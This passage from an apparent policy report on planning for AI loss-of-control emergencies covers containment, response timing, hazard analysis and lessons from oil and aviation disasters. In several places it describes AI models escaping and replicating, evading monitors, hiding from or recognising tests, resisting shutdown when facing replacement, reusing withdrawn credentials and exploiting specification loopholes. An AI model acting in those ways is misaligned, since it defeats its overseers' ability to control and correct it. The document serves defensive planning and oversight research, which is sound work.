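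Governments also seem unprepared to receive such a call. After a 2025 crisis simulation described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, one participant said, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual", though he doubted that anyone could write a plan for every contingency. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes the US government's AI Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that leaves gaps. Some officials have begun to practise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a simulated crisis.

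A contingency plan also needs contacts abroad for incidents that cross borders. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, points out that some organisations could help without waiting for a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

### Containment

Responders contain a system by taking away something it needs. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity, roughly in order of how much harm shutting them down would do.

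Gruetzemacher argues that the method should depend on the kind of incident. In an *adversarial* loss of control, a system intentionally undermines human control. He recommends responding with deliberate escalation, in which increasingly senior officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. An *accidental* loss of control results from the way systems and institutions interact. For this he recommends installing circuit-breakers in advance. These automatically disconnect systems from each other, give people time to investigate, and reset quickly. Nuclear reactors and electricity grids already have such devices.

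| Class | What responders may disrupt | Adversarial: deliberate escalation | Accidental: circuit-breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems | Automatic off switches; compulsory human checks |
| 1 | Important data centres and networks | Denying the system computing power; splitting or closing networks | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators; splitting national networks |
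| 2 | Critical infrastructure in general | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

The distinction between accidents and attacks is sensible but hard to apply in time, and Gruetzemacher concedes that he has not explained how responders would tell which one they face. Treating an attack as an accident is the worse mistake, because the quick reset releases the system, whereas treating an accident as an attack keeps services closed for longer than necessary. When in doubt, responders should probably disable the automatic reset.

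Small-scale containment is fairly easy when a model runs on the developer's own servers. Zhang and colleagues cite Google, which paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 after a problem with the content. To contain copies on rented computers, the developer needs agreements with cloud companies before the emergency. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

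Gradual disempowerment might not trip a circuit-breaker, so it may need a different kind of alarm. For harms that continue without a distinct beginning, Gomez and colleagues suggest the method banks use for fraud, which is to expect some losses and raise the alarm when they exceed a set tolerance. A fixed limit seems better for a gradual takeover, because an alarm that responded only to sudden changes would miss a steady drift. A government could decide now, for example, that taxes on people's work must provide at least 40% of its revenue, but it would still need to work out what to do if the share fell below that limit.

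### Removing the threat

Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system may still exist, and that if responders restore the networks too early, they could have to contain it again. He recommends restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until the checks are complete. After an accident, responders may only need to switch off the mechanism that several systems were using to coordinate.

An adversarial system may resist removal or try to persuade the people examining it, so no single employee should be able to release it. Gruetzemacher discusses a RAND researcher's proposal to build another AI system to hunt down the first. The second system would probably need to be as unconstrained as the first, which would risk another loss of control. Replacing the affected equipment would be safer, but enormously expensive on a large scale.

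Plans can easily omit a test for deciding that the threat has gone. A week without suspicious activity is weak evidence if the system might be hiding, but the pressure to reopen normal services grows every day they are closed. A company should decide beforehand what evidence it will require and who must approve reopening, preferably someone who doesn't lose money while the services are closed.

### Recovery

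Recovery means repairing damage from both the incident and the response. The developer can restore its own service, but hospitals, food distributors and governments have to restore theirs, and they need to know which systems are safe to reconnect. They also need a way to work without the model, perhaps for months. If a tax office has dismissed everyone who could do the job by hand, the developer cannot replace them.

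Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether it keeps society's options open. A government might restore communications quickly by handing them all to one company, but this could concentrate power in a way that is hard to undo.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a "blameless" investigation after an incident, which looks for failures without punishing anyone, so that the people closest to the incident speak honestly. Laws that fine a company for breaking its own safety framework make this harder, because the company's lawyers may advise staff to say as little as possible. The European Code reduces the problem slightly by stating that a report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

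### Twenty-four hours

A hypothetical example shows why the speed of each stage matters. A model escapes, and monitoring staff notice after 4 hours. Verification takes 6 hours, and the decision to shut the model down takes another 12 because executives have to consult a cloud company and a government office. The shutdown takes 2 hours, so the whole response takes 24 hours, and nobody acts to stop the model during the first 22.

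The plan works only if the problem spreads more slowly than the response. Suppose that there is one copy at the start and that responders can shut down no more than 500. If the number of copies doubles every 3 hours, there are 256 after 24 hours and the plan succeeds. If it doubles every 2 hours, there are 4,096 and the plan fails. The company could improve its chances in several ways:

| Change to the plan | Total time | Shortest doubling time it can handle |
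|---|---|---|
| None | 24 hours | 2 hours 41 minutes |
| Responders can shut down 1,000 copies | 24 hours | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Staff notice after 1 hour instead of 4 | 21 hours | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Executives decide in 1 hour instead of 12 | 13 hours | 1 hour 27 minutes |

Faster decisions help most here because the decision was the longest stage. A company can easily speed them up by agreeing in advance that the engineer on duty may isolate a model without asking anyone. It can't authorize the engineer to close a public network, because the company itself doesn't have the legal authority to do so.

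These times are very different from the legal deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities. Suppose the reporting periods start when verification ends, 10 hours after the escape. If there is an imminent danger to life, the developer has 24 hours to report, so without breaking the law it could wait until hour 34, when the response has already succeeded or failed. It could wait until hour 82 under the 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois, and until hour 370 under California's 15-day rule, more than two weeks after the shutdown.

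Reports still help officials warn other companies and learn from what happened. But a developer that needs help with containment has to call the cloud companies and the authorities much earlier, perhaps at hour 4, before it is sure the alarm is real. Even that may be optimistic, since some AI intrusions have gone undetected for months.

### The harm that containment does

Closing a national network for several days could interrupt deliveries of food and medicine, whereas closing one data centre would inconvenience its customers. Gruetzemacher thinks a Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people. In most cases he opposes triggering one automatically, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. He might make an exception when people can no longer carry out containment themselves.

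He also wants circuit-breakers to disconnect systems by default if the breaker itself is compromised. That is reasonable for automated trading, but in an intensive care unit a sudden disconnection could kill a patient. The default there has to be something else, such as handing control to a simpler machine.

Gruetzemacher proposes that responders use a class of containment once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the containment would do. This keeps the response proportionate, but it could make responders wait too long. If damage doubles every 3 hours, an incident that has done an eighth of the damage needed to justify a shutdown will reach that threshold in 9 hours. If the decision takes 12 hours, officials who start deliberating at the one-eighth point will finish 3 hours after the threshold has passed.

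A plan would ideally compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage it is likely to prevent. If shutting down part of a network costs $2 billion and would prevent $20 billion in damage from a real escape, the shutdown is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 10%. If the shutdown would work only half the time, that chance has to exceed 20%. Officials will rarely know these numbers well, but rough estimates made in advance would be better than ones made during an emergency.

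Society can also make containment less harmful by storing food, securing supplies of medicines and keeping backup power. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to be more willing to order a shutdown if they know people will survive it comfortably. This preparation has to be selective, however, because backup generators can power data centres as well as hospitals.

### Where only earlier work helps

Gruetzemacher recommends identifying in advance the conditions that would make it impossible to regain control, and removing them, because no response can work after that point. In the worst incident, regaining control would then be "extremely costly" but still possible.

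One of his examples is a robot that stops working unless people periodically renew its authorisation, with the check built into the hardware so that software cannot override it. Another is a power station with a physical shutdown control that no one can disable through a network. Both measures rely on physical or mathematical limits that would constrain even a superintelligent system, so people would not need to outthink it. But they work only if manufacturers and power companies install them before the emergency.

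He calls this kind of resilience politically tractable because it doesn't require anyone to slow down AI development. That may be too hopeful, since he also says no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe, even though that research would be useful in many other disasters.

Gruetzemacher adds that good preparation might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover by making it less sure of success. This would require a system that weighs its chances and has something to gain by waiting for a better opportunity or something to lose by failing. He acknowledges that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. The model being retired in the earlier example is in that position, so a company shouldn't count on deterring it.

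## Why can no plan foresee every failure?

Gruetzemacher advises removing in advance whatever would make control impossible to regain, but this only works for dangers that somebody has thought of. Engineers have spent decades developing methods for identifying dangers. Anyone who writes a plan for AI should use these methods, although none of them can produce a complete list.

### How engineers look for failures

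The US military introduced *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) in the late 1940s. Engineers go through a system part by part and write down each way a part can fail, called a failure mode, along with its consequences and how anyone would notice. They often score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. An FMEA of a company's procedure for shutting down a model might list a monitor that misses the warning signs, an engineer who is asleep, and a bug in the program that stops the servers.

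To build a *fault tree*, engineers start from a bad outcome, such as "the model is still running an hour after the alarm", and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. Suppose the company has a shutdown program and a manual power switch. If each fails independently once in 100 attempts, both will fail once in 10,000. But suppose the program and the door to the switch room both check staff identities with the same server, which is down once in 500 attempts. The shutdown then fails about once in 476 attempts, 21 times as often, and the engineers will know this only if somebody remembered to include the server in the tree.

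Both methods look mainly for parts that break. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, argue that such methods suit systems that behave predictably and do not learn or develop new abilities, and that AI systems often don't fit that description. An accident can also happen when every part works as intended. For example, a monitor might correctly flag a suspicious session, and a reviewer might read the alert within the half hour the rules allow, but twenty minutes after the model finished.

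*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is meant to find problems of this kind. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Next, they draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back to each controller. For every command in the diagram, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, give it at all, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they write scenarios for how each dangerous case could arise, for example because a controller had outdated information.

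Barrett and colleagues applied STPA only to a simple control system. They left out systems with several AI agents, self-improving AI, and systems with no single controller. They also say nobody knows whether the method would work for superintelligence. Most takeover scenarios involve at least one of these cases.

### An analysis of an imaginary AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code at a fictional frontier company, which they modelled on real companies' public documents. They decided against FMEA and fault trees because both concentrate on individual parts. Fault trees also need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They rejected numerical risk models too, partly because no catastrophic loss of control has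 happened, so they had no past cases for estimating a frequency.

Their STPA diagram contained only three controllers (the safety team, a software engineer and the agent) and seven commands, yet it produced about 250 scenarios, which they grouped into about 30 types. In one type, staff withdraw a permission from the agent, but it can still use a login credential it stored before the change. In another, the shutdown command works only if the agent cooperates. Other types concern people, such as a reviewer who has seen so many harmless alarms that she no longer reacts to real ones.

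Carlucci and colleagues used the second method to examine who does what in published safety frameworks and laws, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents mention four tasks, including reporting incidents and pausing a model, without naming anyone to carry them out. They name an official who can allow wider use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who can restrict its use. Companies may have assigned these jobs internally, but outsiders can't check.

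The third method is to examine how a well-designed system could deteriorate through ordinary use. Staff grant exceptions to permission rules and delete alarm rules that have never caught anything, while reviewers get more and more code to check. Each change may be reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards at the same time. Reviewers also gradually come to judge the agent's work partly against code it wrote earlier.

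Each method revealed problems that the others had missed, so a company that used only one would probably overlook something. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they have not confirmed that any of these problems exist at a real company, and that other analysts would probably have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. They also say that using a language model to generate scenarios may have influenced what they considered. The third method assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover a model that deliberately evades its monitors. The STPA scenarios include false information reaching the safety team, but a list of scenarios can't show how inventive a deceptive model might be.

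### Too many combinations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents even if their staff and equipment are good. In these systems, parts interact in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot easily see, and one event follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices does not necessarily help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

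A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three. An engineer who worked 2,000 hours a year and spent one hour on each would need about two and a half years for the pairs and about 81 years for the groups of three. Doubling the number of parts would roughly quadruple the time for the pairs and multiply the time for the groups of three by about eight.

These numbers exaggerate the problem for most machines, because engineers keep parts separate. If each of the 100 parts connects to only four others, there are 200 direct connections to check. But an AI agent that can read email, write code and spend money connects parts of a company that used to be separate. The connections also change with what people ask the agent to do, so no fixed diagram can show them all.

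AI agents also leave people little time to intervene. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI has reported a 30-minute delay before its monitoring system reviews its internal coding agents' actions. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue 180 commands in that time.

### What a clean test record proves

Tests can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but they reveal little about rare ones. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of happening. The answer is approximately

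p = 3 / n.

After 300 clean trials, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that an AI attempts to escape in fewer than one in a million tasks would take about three million clean tests. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such researchers, also advises them to check how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects, because a trial also appears clean if nobody noticed the harm.

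Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion for software in aircraft and industrial plants. If an observer knows only how long a program has run without failing, the program has only an even chance, as far as the observer can tell, of running that long again without failure. By the same formula, a program that has run for 30 days has about an 8% chance of surviving another year. Aviation often requires failure rates of around one in a billion hours. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

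Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and those that remain rarely cause one. In one set of records that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, increasing the total testing time almost twelvefold made the average time to the next failure less than four times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. If a company ran 10,000 copies at once, each of these faults would cause an error about twice a year.

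A developer's record of safe models is not enough to show that its next one will be safe. If its last five models were safe and we know nothing else, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives a 1 in 7 chance that the next one will be unsafe, which is far too high a risk of catastrophe. The formula probably underestimates the risk for a frontier model, because it assumes that every model is equally difficult to make safe, whereas each new frontier model is usually more capable than the last.

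In a 2011 follow-up article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini reported that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt had therefore shifted to whether the simulation, and the program that judges the results, could be trusted. This is also the main doubt for AI. A developer can easily run three million tests, but if they are all variations on 50 tasks, they are far from three million independent trials, and they show little about the thousands of uses customers will invent later.

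### Failures of a new kind

Planners can also learn from past incidents, but even a long record leaves out the kinds that have not happened yet. While breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate how common those unseen kinds are. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If a register contains 1,000 AI incidents and 60 of them are the only ones of their kind, the next incident has about a 6% chance of being of a new kind.

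If we pick one of the register's 1,000 incidents at random and treat it as a future incident, there is a 6% chance that none of the other 999 is like it. An agency that receives another 50 reports should therefore expect about three new kinds of incident, even if its plan covers everything in the register.

The estimate assumes that incidents are independent, that they keep coming from the same source, that the register is a fair sample of them, and that people agree on what counts as a kind. AI incidents violate all of these assumptions:

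- The same model runs in thousands of places, so one flaw can produce many reports. If it added 1,000 identical reports to the register, the estimate would fall from 6% to 3%, although nobody would have learned anything about other kinds of failure.
- Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may fail in ways that the old one could not.
- The reporting laws of the US states leave out many near misses, so the register would be missing some kinds from the start.
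- Analysts can classify incidents broadly or narrowly. Someone who files everything under "software fault" will never see a new kind.

The first two problems make the estimate too low, and the fourth can make it too low or too high. The estimate also gives every incident equal weight, regardless of the damage it does. A new kind of failure might make up 6% of incidents but cause most of the harm, especially if nobody has prepared for it.

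### Gaps in the rules

The instructions in safety plans and laws never cover every case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the instructions people give AI systems to contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation, and economists have long accepted that hardly anyone can write one. Even a simple agreement, such as a farmer's promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

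People leave gaps in contracts because they can't think of everything, writing it all down would cost too much, or a court couldn't verify the facts. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, AI designers leave gaps for similar reasons. A program that OpenAI trained to score points in a boat-racing game learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such faulty specifications are routine and largely unavoidable. Contracts still work tolerably well because courts and customs fill in what the parties left out. A farmer doesn't need a special clause to know that rotten peas are unacceptable, but designers would have to build a comparable understanding into an AI system.

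Gaps in a plan matter more when a capable system is searching for the best way to reach a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, explained why in his Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose that designers tell an AI system to make people happy, and it finds that giving them heroin works best. If the designers forbid heroin, the next best option is probably another drug that has nearly the same effect but is not covered by the rule. They can forbid that drug too, but as the system becomes more capable, it has more options and may find another way around the rules.

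Yudkowsky's argument applies under three conditions: the system chooses actions by searching for ones that achieve its goal, there are too many similar actions for people to list, and the system lacks a full account of what people value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because it has only nine squares, so a designer can forbid a program to play in the centre and be certain that no other square is almost the centre. Businesses often meet all three conditions. After legislators ban a profitable practice, companies tend to adopt a similar one that barely complies.

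Today's language models seem to weaken the third condition, because they can usually tell that somebody who forbids heroin would also object to fentanyl. But a system may understand what people meant and still not act on it. In their February 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were exploiting loopholes in tests more often than before. This means that a long list of prohibitions gives less protection as systems become more capable, though it doesn't prove that every prohibition will fail. If a contingency plan blocks three escape routes, a capable system may try a fourth. Yudkowsky therefore prefers to list what a system is allowed to do rather than what it is forbidden to do.

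### When a model recognises the test

Engineers can test a bridge by driving heavy lorries over it, because the bridge will respond the same way to the same weight next year. But an AI system may behave well only during tests, including shutdown drills, if it can tell them from real use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model rated a test record above a real one about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The experiment does not show that models think about this when nobody asks them, or that they behave differently if they do. Newer models may well be better at telling the two apart.

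A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so that testers learn something only from the tests it mistakes for real use. The model passes three million tests:

| Share of tests that the model mistakes for real use | Tests that are informative | Highest plausible failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
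| 10% | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0% | 0 | No limit |

The testers see three million clean results in every row, and they may not know which row applies to them. They could not find out by running more tests of the same kind. They would need more realistic tests, or some way to learn what the model believes about its situation.

When a model can recognise tests, passing them is weak evidence that it is honest, because a deceptive model could produce the same results. Recognising tests doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous, since an honest model would pass them whether it recognised them or not.

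### Must the first attempt succeed?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that people can safely test their methods of controlling AI only on systems that are too weak to take over. The methods must then work on the first system that is strong enough, because if they fail, there will be no second attempt. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

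The usual reply is that smaller failures will come first and people will learn from them. A moderately capable system may try to escape and fail, as may already have happened in some of the 2026 incidents. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical attempt, but argued that people can learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures.

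Christiano's distinction is important, but it leaves open how much people would have to learn. Suppose that a powerful system could exploit any of ten flaws in its developer's safeguards, and that failures of weaker systems have a 90% chance of revealing each flaw, independently of the others. The developer then has only a 35% chance of finding all ten. If the chance for each flaw is 99%, the chance of finding all ten rises to 90%. Early failures can therefore greatly improve the developer's odds, but only if they reveal nearly all the flaws that matter.

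Some flaws may not appear in weaker systems. Testing a system that can't plan far ahead will not show what happens when a system waits for a better opportunity. Developers might also learn the wrong lesson from a failure. If they train a model until it stops misbehaving in tests, they may have made it safer or only taught it to recognise tests.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on there being something like a single critical attempt. This is most plausible if AI abilities increase suddenly, perhaps because of automated AI research. If they increase slowly, and many systems of similar strength are in use, the first serious attempt might do great damage but leave people able to recover. Gradual disempowerment involves no critical attempt, although people could still notice it too late.

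Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that nobody can fully rehearse for the first system that could take over, but this alone doesn't show that the first attempt will probably fail. Its chances depend on how closely the last systems people can safely test resemble that one, and there is little evidence about this yet.

### Why incomplete plans are still useful

A plan can be well worth having even if it misses some failures. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a serious accidental loss of control, and a plan prevents the failures it lists, which account for 70% of this risk. The yearly chance then falls to 1.5%, and the chance of at least one such accident in ten years falls from about 40% to 14%.

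A partial plan gives less protection against an adversarial system. If a system has ten equally good ways to escape and a plan blocks seven of them, the system may use one of the other three. The plan probably won't reduce the risk by 70%, but it still helps, because guards have fewer routes to watch and the system may need more time to find an open one. Regulators should therefore be careful about judging a plan by the share of known failures it covers.

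People can also prepare for some failures without knowing their cause. Cutting a server off from the network can stop a model from spreading whether the problem is a bug, a human intruder or a deliberate escape.

In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained of a similar misunderstanding of their work. Some people had used their arguments to defend the existing way of certifying aircraft software, reasoning that regulators were right to approve software without proof of the required reliability because nobody could provide it. Littlewood and Strigini thought that engineers should instead collect evidence about which safety methods work and design systems that are easier to test.

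An AI law could require developers to state which failures they looked for, how they looked, and what they left out. Carlucci and colleagues did this in their own study and described two possible failure patterns that they had considered and dropped. The US state laws list ten topics that a framework must address, but none specifically concerns what the framework leaves out.

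## How have legally required plans worked in other dangerous industries?

For decades, governments have required companies to plan for oil spills, platform fires, reactor accidents and bank failures. Some companies have since faced the kind of emergency they planned for, and official inquiries have compared their plans with what happened. Similar legal duties have produced both useful and useless plans.

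### Fantasy documents

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska. State law required Alyeska, the company that ran the local oil terminal, to have a plan for cleaning up spills, and state officials had approved it. Alyeska had promised to have equipment at a spill within about five hours. But its barge was out of service for repairs and took about 14 hours to arrive.

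In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke examined the plans for Prince William Sound and others like them. He calls them "fantasy documents" because they have no chance of working but reassure people that somebody is in control. Clarke told the environmental magazine Grist (2010) why companies and officials accept such plans. He said that crews can recover much of a small spill on an enclosed waterway, where the oil stays still, but that nobody had ever dealt successfully with a large spill on the open sea. A company that admitted this would give its opponents an argument against drilling, and a regulator would have to explain why it had allowed the drilling. After Clarke gave a talk on the subject, a man in the audience quietly agreed with him but added that "we kind of have to pretend" to have an answer.

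Clarke's idea explains the motives well, but it is harder to use as a test, because any untried plan might be a fantasy. He doesn't claim that all plans are fantasies. He thinks the chemical industry generally plans well and airlines plan very well, partly because pilots can report dangers anonymously and without fear of punishment. It is useful to ask whether anyone has ever done what a plan promises on the same scale.

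### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Offshore oil companies had to show the federal regulator that they could respond "quickly and effectively" to a spill, including the worst possible spill from any of their wells. BP's spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico, last revised in June 2009, had the regulator's approval when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people.

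The US Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011) found that the plan complied with federal rules and that, on paper, it should have been more than adequate. BP had prepared for a much faster flow of oil than the one that occurred:

| | Barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Worst case in BP's regional plan | 250,000 |
| BP's worst case for the well that blew out | 162,000 |
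| Skimming capacity listed in the plan | almost 492,000 |
| Estimated flow at the start of the spill | about 60,000 |
| Oil that skimmers removed, on average | about 1,700 |

National Geographic puts the total spill at 4.9 million barrels over 87 days, and the Coast Guard's reviewers report that mechanical equipment removed about 3% of the oil. Together, these estimates imply that the equipment removed roughly 147,000 barrels, an amount the skimmers could have collected in just over seven hours at their stated capacity.

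The 492,000 barrels came from a federal formula that based a skimmer's capacity on how much liquid its pump could move, reduced by 80% to allow for poor conditions. The formula did not account for how much oil such machines had ever collected at sea, and the reviewers concluded that it was highly inaccurate. In practice, responders also had to keep skimmers out of a five-mile safety zone around the well. A careful reader could have noticed in advance that the plan listed room for only about 300,000 barrels of recovered liquid, which the skimmers would have filled in 15 hours at their supposed rate unless other vessels kept taking it away.

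But nobody seems to have read the plan carefully. It named walruses and sea lions among the wildlife to protect, although neither lives in the Gulf, and listed a scientist who had been dead for years as an emergency contact. Other oil companies' plans had similar mistakes, because they contained text copied from older plans for the Arctic. BP did not show how it had calculated its figure of 250,000 barrels, so the regulator could not check it. The Coast Guard, which would lead the response to a spill, had the right to comment on such plans but had not recently done so in the Gulf. Many of its staff in senior positions in the response had never seen BP's plan.

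The rules also left out the most important task, stopping the oil at its source. Devices that engineers designed and fitted after the blowout captured about 17% of the oil, more than skimming, burning and chemical dispersants dealt with combined. Later in 2010, the regulator began requiring deepwater drilling companies to show that they could obtain equipment for capping and containing a well, and the industry built such equipment in advance. The Coast Guard's reviewers also recommended that companies give officials enough data to verify the companies' estimates of a well's flow.

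The reviewers credited the planning system with dealing effectively with about 1,500 spills a year since 1990, and the command structure that agencies had agreed beforehand worked well in the Gulf. But with this success, large spills became rare, so fewer Coast Guard staff had experience of one, and both government and industry cut their spending on preparation. Planners had also concentrated on tankers because of the *Exxon Valdez*. In the government's own plan for southeast Louisiana, the worst case was a tanker hitting an offshore structure, and the largest blowout considered was only 20,000 barrels a day.

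### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Britain once regulated oil platforms mainly through detailed rules about equipment and procedures. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp argue that companies focused on following the rules and had little reason to study the dangers of their own platforms.

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea restarted a pump after maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and the fires that followed destroyed the platform. According to AIChE's *Piper Alpha Case History*, which summarizes the official inquiry for chemical engineers, 165 of the 226 people on board died, along with two rescuers.

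Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found that the staff had not been adequately trained for a major emergency, according to the energy secretary's account in Hansard (1990), the record of British parliamentary debates. Far fewer people might have died in the living quarters if someone had told them to get out by any means they could. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found faults. The operator, Occidental, had paid a fine after an earlier accident in which its permit-to-work system broke down. Each shift is supposed to learn from this system which equipment is out of use, and failings in the system probably contributed to the disaster as well.

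Cullen recommended that the operator of each platform write a safety case showing that the company managed safety adequately, had identified and controlled the major hazards, and would provide people with a temporary refuge and a way to escape. Under the regulations that followed, the company also had to reduce the risks from major accidents to the lowest level that was reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, became responsible for judging the cases. Since 30 November 1995, it has been illegal to operate an installation in British waters without a safety case that HSE has accepted.

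HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995 its assessors had raised 13 issues that companies had to resolve before their safety cases could be accepted, and 575 that might prevent acceptance. In response, companies installed or modified equipment and improved the fire protection of escape routes. HSE thought that the expectation of such questions might have improved safety at least as much, because companies looked for problems before submitting their cases.

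Managers generally supported the new system but complained about paperwork. One drilling company had to write separate safety cases for installations of identical design. Workers were less familiar with the documents than Cullen might have hoped. In a survey of 1,102 workers, more than one in five thought that HSE, rather than the companies, wrote the safety cases.

### Did safety cases prevent accidents?

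In an early assessment, HSE examined safety cases for 13 installations and added up the accident deaths that the companies' risk models predicted. The predicted total fell from 4 a year before the planned improvements to 1.19 afterwards, but three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE warned that other changes in the industry had probably contributed.

Acheampong and colleagues studied leaks of oil and gas, which can start a fire like the one on Piper Alpha. They found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for the age, type and location of installations. That is a fall of about 40% over the whole period. They regard this as evidence that the companies and the regulator were committed to reducing major hazards.

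The evidence that safety cases caused the fall is weaker than this suggests. The study begins in 1995, so it cannot compare leaks before and after the change in the law, and the trend is no longer statistically significant once oil prices are included. The fall also came late. The study's yearly estimates show little change between 1995 and 2004, and only in 2008 to 2010 were leaks about 40% below the starting level. (The estimate for 2011 is several times higher, which is hard to reconcile with the falling counts reported elsewhere in the study.) Safety cases may have brought most of their benefit before 1995, while companies were preparing them. But the later fall could also be explained by HSE's special inspection programme on the condition of offshore equipment, which ran from 2004 to 2007.

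The worst leaks have become much rarer. *Hydrocarbon Releases* (2026), by the industry trade body OEUK, gives provisional figures showing no major leaks in 2024 or 2025 and a fall from 27 to 19 in the next most serious category. But HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) reports that inspectors still find serious failings in how companies isolate equipment before working on it. The same kind of failing preceded the explosion on Piper Alpha.

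No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since 1988, but this is limited evidence that safety cases worked. If such disasters would otherwise have happened once every 20 years on average, there would still be about a 15% chance of having none in 38 years. Safety cases probably helped, mainly because HSE could refuse them and kept inspecting afterwards, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement they caused.

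### A safety case that was only paperwork

The British armed forces also adopted safety cases, but with a very different result. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had been present in the design for many years.

Ministry of Defence rules required a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed most of it by 2004. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the 2009 Nimrod Review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, approved the work without reading the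 reports. Ministry officials also accepted the safety case too readily, because they assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe.

An honest and competent safety case would probably have drawn attention to the hot pipe. The Nimrod's safety case instead made people more confident without giving them a reason to be. HSE was separate from the North Sea oil companies and could stop them from operating, whereas the ministry bought the Nimrod, flew it and judged its safety. In 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, which had more independence from the people who buy and fly military aircraft.

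Haddon-Cave still believed in the basic idea of safety cases. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for dangers instead of trying to prove that the aircraft was safe. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand, and to involve the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

### Three Mile Island and Shoreham

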